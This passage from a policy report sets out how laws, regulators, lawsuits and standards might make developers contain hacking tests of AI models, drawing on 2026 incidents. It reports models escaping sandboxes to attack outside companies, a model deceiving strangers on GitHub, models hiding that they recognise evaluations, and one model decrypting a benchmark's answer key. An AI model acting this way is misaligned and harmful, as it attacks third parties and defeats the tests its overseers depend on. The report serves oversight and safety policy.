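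The cases in Irregular's environments fit California's act much less well. Anthropic's and Meta's models attacked outsiders, but the public accounts do not describe them deceiving their developers. Mythos 5 did try to deceive people on GitHub during AISI's test, but they were strangers, and AISI is not the model's developer. New York modelled the final version of its act closely on California's, so it probably has the same gap.

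The reporting deadlines would have made little difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both went public within a week of connecting the first attacks to their own models, well within California's 15-day limit. That limit starts at discovery, and the long delays came before then, while the evidence went unread. A duty to search the records after each round of tests might have shortened those delays.

The objection is also incomplete, because these laws have other requirements. California requires developers to have a framework that covers internal use, and the framework can include hacking tests. A developer that breaks its own framework can be penalised even if there is no reportable incident. It is fairer to criticise the laws for letting developers decide how much to promise about containment, and for defining incidents so narrowly that a model can break into several companies without the developer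 having to report it.

#### Proposals for stronger laws

California may close part of this gap. On November 18, 2026, it released a report that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned, which proposes independent monitors at AI companies and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would work with the legislature on the recommendations starting in January. Monitors present during tests could notice problems months before an annual audit would, but they would need technical skill and access to network records to understand what they were watching.

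In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan has outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI legislation, which usually means that states may add stricter rules but not weaker ones. A federal minimum would suit containment, since an attack from a testing environment can cross state lines in seconds. Hashim and colleagues consider the outlook for quick federal legislation grim but not hopeless, and think the states are more likely to act fast.

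### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the largest penalties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For the hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

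The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. A voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable even if nobody dies, so its definition would fit the attack on Hugging Face much better than California's does. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to show that it complies with the act in some other way.

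Whether any of this applies to hacking tests is disputed. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the 2026 tests outside the Commission's authority, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument is strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which never went on the market.

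One reply is that the exemption does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", and a model that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. But the act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That sounds like a planned field trial, and it would be a stretch to apply that definition to a test that was supposed to stay in a sandbox.

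The better reply is that the act requires providers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use. A provider could hardly do that if everything before release were exempt. This argument is most persuasive for models already on sale in Europe that the provider is still testing. The exemption may well apply to a model that has never been available to customers in Europe.

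The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The attack on Hugging Face and the first Anthropic incidents happened before the Commission's powers began on August 2, which may complicate any fine. The Commission could still examine how the companies test their models now.

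### Lawsuits and investigations after the fact

American authorities are already acting under existing laws. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

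These cases can cover tests before release because they depend on harm or deception, not the stage of the product. California's case may depend largely on what OpenAI knew from the warning signs in May and June. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If accurate, the report would help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable.

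A court ruling could itself set a standard. In a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs' owner had not given them working radios, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise reject an evaluator's defence that open internet access was common practice.

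Investigations can also lead to audits. When the FTC settles a data security case, it often requires the company to have an outside assessor examine its security every two years for 20 years. A settlement with an AI developer could require similar assessments of its testing environments, with penalties for violating the order. The order would bind only that developer, and the FTC would have to prove or negotiate each case separately.

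The main weakness of this route is that someone usually has to suffer harm first. Cases also take years. The authorities can pursue only the incidents they know about, so the threat of liability may affect what developers choose to disclose.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

A purely national rule would leave out many of the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents. Irregular is in Israel, AISI in Britain and Moonshot AI in China. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between nations. His office said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

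Independent checks and incident disclosure are the two parts of the compact relevant to hacking tests. The compact has no agreed text yet, so it is unclear whether they would apply before release or who would do the checking. Such agreements usually rely on each government to carry out its promises at home. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain may at first have no statute for enforcing them.

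Even a vague agreement could help if it led governments to recognise one another's audits. An evaluator working for developers in several countries could then pass one examination instead of several, and would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules.

### The routes side by side

| Route | Who writes the rules | Tests before release | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
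| Developer's contract with its testers | The developer | Covered | The developer | Probably loss of access to models |
| Planned standards body (SAFA) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Covered, according to the plans | Auditors that SAFA accredits | Not announced |
| FINRA-style body (Hassabis) | Industry, with a public agency's approval if it follows FINRA fully | Could be covered | The body's own examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion, as at FINRA |
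| Aircraft-style certification (Amodei) | A public agency | Covered if it copies the rules for test flights | The agency, perhaps with help from developers | No certificate, or its withdrawal |
| White House accord | Each company, with shared standards to follow | Probably covered | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | No legal penalty under the accord |
| June 2026 executive order | The US government | Tests the model, not the developer's sandboxes | Government testers | None, since taking part is voluntary |
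| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Legislatures, with much left to developers' own frameworks in California | Partly covered | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation in California and New York |
| EU AI Act | EU lawmakers, with a voluntary code | Disputed | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or limits on sale |
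| Lawsuits and FTC investigations | Courts and agencies, case by case | Covered if harm or deception occurs | Investigators, after the event | Damages, penalties or binding orders |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that join | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

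## What stands in the way of industry-wide adoption

After the summer of 2026, most of the organisations involved agreed that hacking tests needed better containment, but they found it harder to agree on common rules. Eleven days before the White House accord, an official there complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything" (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). The disagreement has practical and legal causes, and there are also reasons to doubt that every developer should test in the same way.

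### Time and cost

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to examine an environment before a test or read the records afterwards. A developer that allows more time may release its model later than its rivals. Rapid development and soaring computing costs were already putting pressure on the researchers who test advanced models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

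A rushed check can also miss problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose its incidents quickly and had a huge number of transcripts, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The agent missed the January incident. AISI took longer over its repairs, needing about two months and the work of several teams before it could resume most of its evaluations.

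A simple game shows how competition can discourage checks. Two developers are each about to release a model, and each can either check its tests thoroughly, which takes two weeks, or rush. All the numbers are invented:

- Each developer earns 10 points if both release at the same time.
- If only one rushes, it releases first and takes 4 points of business from the other.
- Checking costs 1 point in staff time.
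- Rushing costs a developer 2 points on average through incidents, and costs its rival 2 points as well, because an incident damages trust in the whole industry.

Each cell gives A's points first and B's second.

| No rule | B checks | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 9, 9 | 3, 12 |
| A rushes | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

A and B each earn 3 points more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn 6, although both would earn 9 if they checked. The table also leaves out the losses of strangers whose systems a model attacks.

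Let g be the business gained by releasing first, c the cost of checking, and h the developer's own expected loss from incidents. Rushing pays when

g + c > h

which here is 4 + 1 > 2. Now suppose a binding rule requires the checks. An auditor catches a developer that skipped them with probability q, and the penalty is F. Rushing then pays only when

g + c > h + qF

If the auditor catches half of all violations and the penalty is 8 points, rushing costs an extra 4 points on average.

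| Audited rule | B checks | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 9, 9 | 3, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each developer now does better by checking, whatever the other does. The rule needs both the audit and the penalty. If the auditor caught only 5% of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 60 points to keep checking the better choice. The White House accord has no legal penalty and leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) points out in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*. In the game, this means that the penalty, F, is close to zero and each company influences its own chance of being caught, q.

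An audit could help even without a penalty. The same developers release models repeatedly, so each might be willing to check its models as long as the others do. At present, developers cannot see whether the others are checking, but they could if audit results were published.

The game explains some of the failures of 2026 better than others. Testing a network connection takes far less than two weeks, so g and c are tiny and a developer has a selfish reason to run the test. Competition more plausibly explains skipping a slow review of transcripts. AISI made a serious mistake even though it had no product to release. Anthropic and OpenAI paused tests voluntarily after their incidents, which suggests that h rises sharply once the public is watching. The pressure to skip slow checks remains and will probably grow again as public attention fades.

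### Confidentiality

Transcripts of hacking tests that went wrong are risky to share. In such tests, Anthropic's models read users' chat histories and one person's private information, so the transcripts may contain that data. A model's written reasoning may also help rivals imitate it. Transcripts also show how to solve the exercise, and if they end up in the training data of later models, the exercise becomes useless for testing them.

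*Position* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the problem as one of "mutual privacy", in which developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to keep their test questions from developers. A shared practice that required full disclosure would fail both. The developer usually has more power because it decides what evaluators can see.

OpenAI's recent record shows how slow progress has been. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of the pledge.

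Companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share, though the errors METR encountered in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis are a reason for caution.

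An audit of containment avoids much of this conflict, because the auditor mainly needs the network rules, the logs and permission to test the connections. The victims' data is harder to handle, because the victims never agreed to take part. Irregular wants an agreement on sharing transcripts to be in place before each test. That agreement could require the evaluator to remove personal data from the auditor's copy and keep a sealed original for the victim and any official investigation.

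### Liability for what a search reveals

A developer that publishes an account of an incident may give a plaintiff or regulator evidence to use against it. Most of the 2026 incidents became public because companies searched their own records and reported what they found. A cautious lawyer might advise other companies to search less, particularly now that California has sued OpenAI.

There is also no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations, and nobody outside the companies knows how their contracts divide responsibility, according to ComplexDiscovery. A developer and its evaluator could each fear that a frank report would shift the blame onto it.

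The law on record-keeping also gives companies an incentive to delete records early. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records for a lawsuit, but the duty to keep them generally begins only when the party can reasonably anticipate the lawsuit. A company that routinely deleted its transcripts after a month might destroy evidence of an attack before it knew of any reason to keep the transcripts.

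There is little direct evidence that liability has already stopped anyone from disclosing incidents. Meta has published much less about its incident than Anthropic has, but its reasons are unknown. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September and proposed a voluntary system for public incident reports, with outside auditors for complex cases, according to Curi. Those disclosures came before California's lawsuit, so the next few months will be a better test of whether liability discourages disclosure.

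A law could make it safer to report a problem than to stay silent about it. One model is American aviation, where a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation involved an accident. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", which would legally protect good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow established best practice. They want these protections to be narrow so that nobody escapes responsibility for real harm.

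A developer could receive a lower fine for reporting an incident quickly, while the victim kept the right to sue for damages. The developer would still have some reason to stay silent, since damages may cost more than the fine. Compulsory reporting would help only if developers also had to keep records and search them, since they could otherwise avoid the reporting deadline by not looking for incidents.

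### Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals, so developers might worry that a court would treat a joint safety standard as a cartel. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, writing as The Monopoly Problem (2026), thinks the legal risk depends on what the developers agree to.

He thinks a plain agreement to slow innovation is unlikely to work. American courts have generally not supported such agreements, and competitors can't be trusted to choose the pace that is best for everyone else. Courts have been far more tolerant of genuine standards. They judge these under the "rule of reason", which requires a challenger to show that the group has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A body covering a whole industry usually has market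 power, so most cases depend on whether the standard limits competition.

In Hovenkamp's leading example, a manufacturer of commercial refrigerators sued after a standards organisation rejected its design, and the court sided with the organisation. The standard set reasonable requirements that manufacturers could read before selling anything. To win, the manufacturer had to show discrimination or clearly anticompetitive conduct.

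Standards bodies are harmed when members abuse the process to block rival products. In one case, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a vote to keep plastic conduit out of a building code, regardless of its merits. In another, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve.

A rule that a sandbox may reach only permitted addresses looks much more like the refrigerator standard than like an agreement to slow down, because it applies equally to every developer and doesn't limit what anyone can sell. A shared minimum testing period is legally riskier. It would remove the advantage of releasing first, which makes it attractive in the two-developer game, but rivals who adopted it among themselves would be agreeing on when to release their products. A legislature or regulator could impose the same period with much less legal difficulty.

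In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

For containment, the companies probably don't need one. They can reduce the remaining risk by publishing the standard, letting developers that fail it appeal, and giving a vote to small developers and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These steps would also ease the suspicion that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their planned standards body for themselves.

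### Too few independent auditors

Few organisations have audited the most advanced AI models. Even AISI, one of the largest, assessed only 30 models in the two years to 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. Yet the White House wants each company in the accord to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, while lawmakers are still learning what audits involve, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

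The field is also close-knit. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he did so after the investigation had ended. METR had also recently hired someone from Anthropic. These ties would make a sceptical reader want a second auditor, though they don't show that METR's findings were wrong. Companies and safety officials reply that people who have worked on advanced models are well suited to evaluating them.

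A government evaluator isn't automatically more independent. Officials at CAISI, the American testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The shortage is less serious for containment. Thousands of security professionals know how to check a firewall, search network logs and rehearse an emergency shutdown. Large contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. A team could combine such people with one or two specialists in AI agents, who would matter most in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where the models exploited previously unknown flaws.

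### Developers and testers outside the agreements

No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and China is not one of the ten members of the international network of government institutes (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Even in Britain, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

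Open-weight models create a wider gap in coverage. Frontier Security could test Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot AI, and so could anyone else who downloaded the model, including a university or a criminal. A standard that bound only developers would not cover these testers. Auditors could not check them all either, because nobody can list everyone who has downloaded a model.

Standards can still reach many of these testers through the tools they use. If a widely used framework such as AISI's Inspect blocked internet access by default and warned anyone who enabled it, even testers who had never read a standard would get some protection. Cloud providers could also require customers to follow basic containment rules for hacking tests, although they would have trouble telling which customers were running them.

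Partial coverage is also worth having. When one evaluator closes an open connection, third parties its models might have attacked are safer, whether or not a laboratory in Beijing does the same. Competition is the harder problem. A developer outside the agreement can skip the slow checks and release first, which restores the advantage g from the game. American and Chinese officials planned talks in September, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw an opening to discuss safety. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which some people thought unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. A shared containment test would require much less of them, since neither side would have to show the other its models.

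### Standards that lag behind the models

Writing a formal standard can take years, but models change within months. In October 2026, AISI acknowledged that progress had outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during development.

AISI plans to work out good practice first and leave formal standards until later. This makes sense for details such as how to configure a gateway or instruct an AI monitor, but less sense for a rule such as "test every outside connection before the run". Bishop and Heberlein wrote about isolated research networks in 1996, and the basic advice has hardly changed since. A standards body could set such rules now and keep the technical details in a separate guide, revised every few months, though even frequent revision would not have warned OpenAI of flaws that nobody knew about.

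### The case against uniformity

If every developer used the same testing environment, a fault in it would affect all of them at once. The beta-factor model describes this shared-fault problem, and Irregular's customers have already experienced it. In two weeks, OpenAI's models found two ways through the package service that OpenAI used. If a standard had required every developer to install that service, every other developer's sandbox would have had the same flaws.

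Audits can also all miss the same problem. If every auditor tried to reach the same ten websites, none would find an open route to an eleventh. A standard could require auditors to test for outside connections but let them choose their methods, and a second auditor could occasionally repeat the work using a different method.

#### Checklists and judgement

A written list can also encourage people to stop thinking. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

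Evidence from medicine on safety checklists is mixed. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a short surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Ontario later required its hospitals to use surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 of them. The studies differ in many ways, so they don't prove that compulsion caused the different results. But they suggest that reporting compliance with a checklist is not enough to reproduce the benefits of using it well.

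Checklists are most useful for simple steps that experts forget, such as checking an internet connection, but deciding whether a new model is too capable for an old environment takes judgement. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the audit process but let auditors choose their methods and criteria, and change the scope when they find something unexpected.

#### Models that recognise a test

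A model may more easily recognise a familiar environment as a test, and might then hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model was sure, and AISI was testing its alignment, not its hacking ability. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a model will mistake a test for ordinary use.

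Models can recognise that they are being evaluated without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, expects more capable models to become better at concealing this awareness.

Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one experiment it discusses, awareness of a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. In another, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated. Anthropic's reviewers linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But, as cheema (2026) complains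 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company published little or nothing on whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

Publishing a detailed standard could make it easier for models to recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models scored as safer on benchmarks after researchers trained them on artificial documents about how evaluations work, even though the models never mentioned being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) raises the same concern about what models learn in training. A public standard that described every test would also explain how evaluations work, and later models would probably learn from it.

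Recognising a particular test is worse than suspecting a test in general, because the model can then look for the answers. When ordinary searching failed on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of difficult web searches, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Across 1,266 problems, it succeeded twice and failed in another 16 attempts. This is a good reason to keep exercises secret and replace them often.

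Believing that everything is a test can make a model a greater containment risk. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Making tests harder to recognise would therefore not replace closing the sandbox.

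#### Fixing outcomes and leaving designs free

A standard can avoid much of this by specifying results instead of designs. For example, AISI (2026) states in its account of the July incident that an environment must prevent a model from causing harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Developers could meet that requirement with different networks, software and scenarios.

| Aim | Result the standard could fix | Choices left to the tester |
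|---|---|---|
| Containment | The model can reach only permitted addresses, and someone has tested this before the run | Type of sandbox, network and package service |
| Monitoring | Monitors catch a set share of harmless out-of-scope actions that an auditor has planted | Fixed rules, AI monitors or both |
| Stopping | Staff can end any run within a set time, as a rehearsal has shown | Software and staffing |
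| Realistic behaviour | The developer reports how often the model mentions a test, both in evaluations and in ordinary use | Scenarios, names and tasks |

At least one developer already measures how often its model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rate for the model Beam in safety evaluations with the rate in ordinary traffic. The two were similar except in tests of jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), where the developer expected a difference. The report also warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so a good result is only weak evidence.

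Auditors must be able to test the required results. "No model will harm an outsider" is the right aim, but incidents are so rare that a careless evaluator could go months without one and appear to comply. Small evaluators may also prefer a prescribed design to a list of results, because they can't afford to design their own environment. A standards body could offer them two or three tested, optional designs. If most evaluators then chose the same one, they would again share some of the risk of a flaw in it, and the body would need to know who was using it so that it could warn them all when someone found one.
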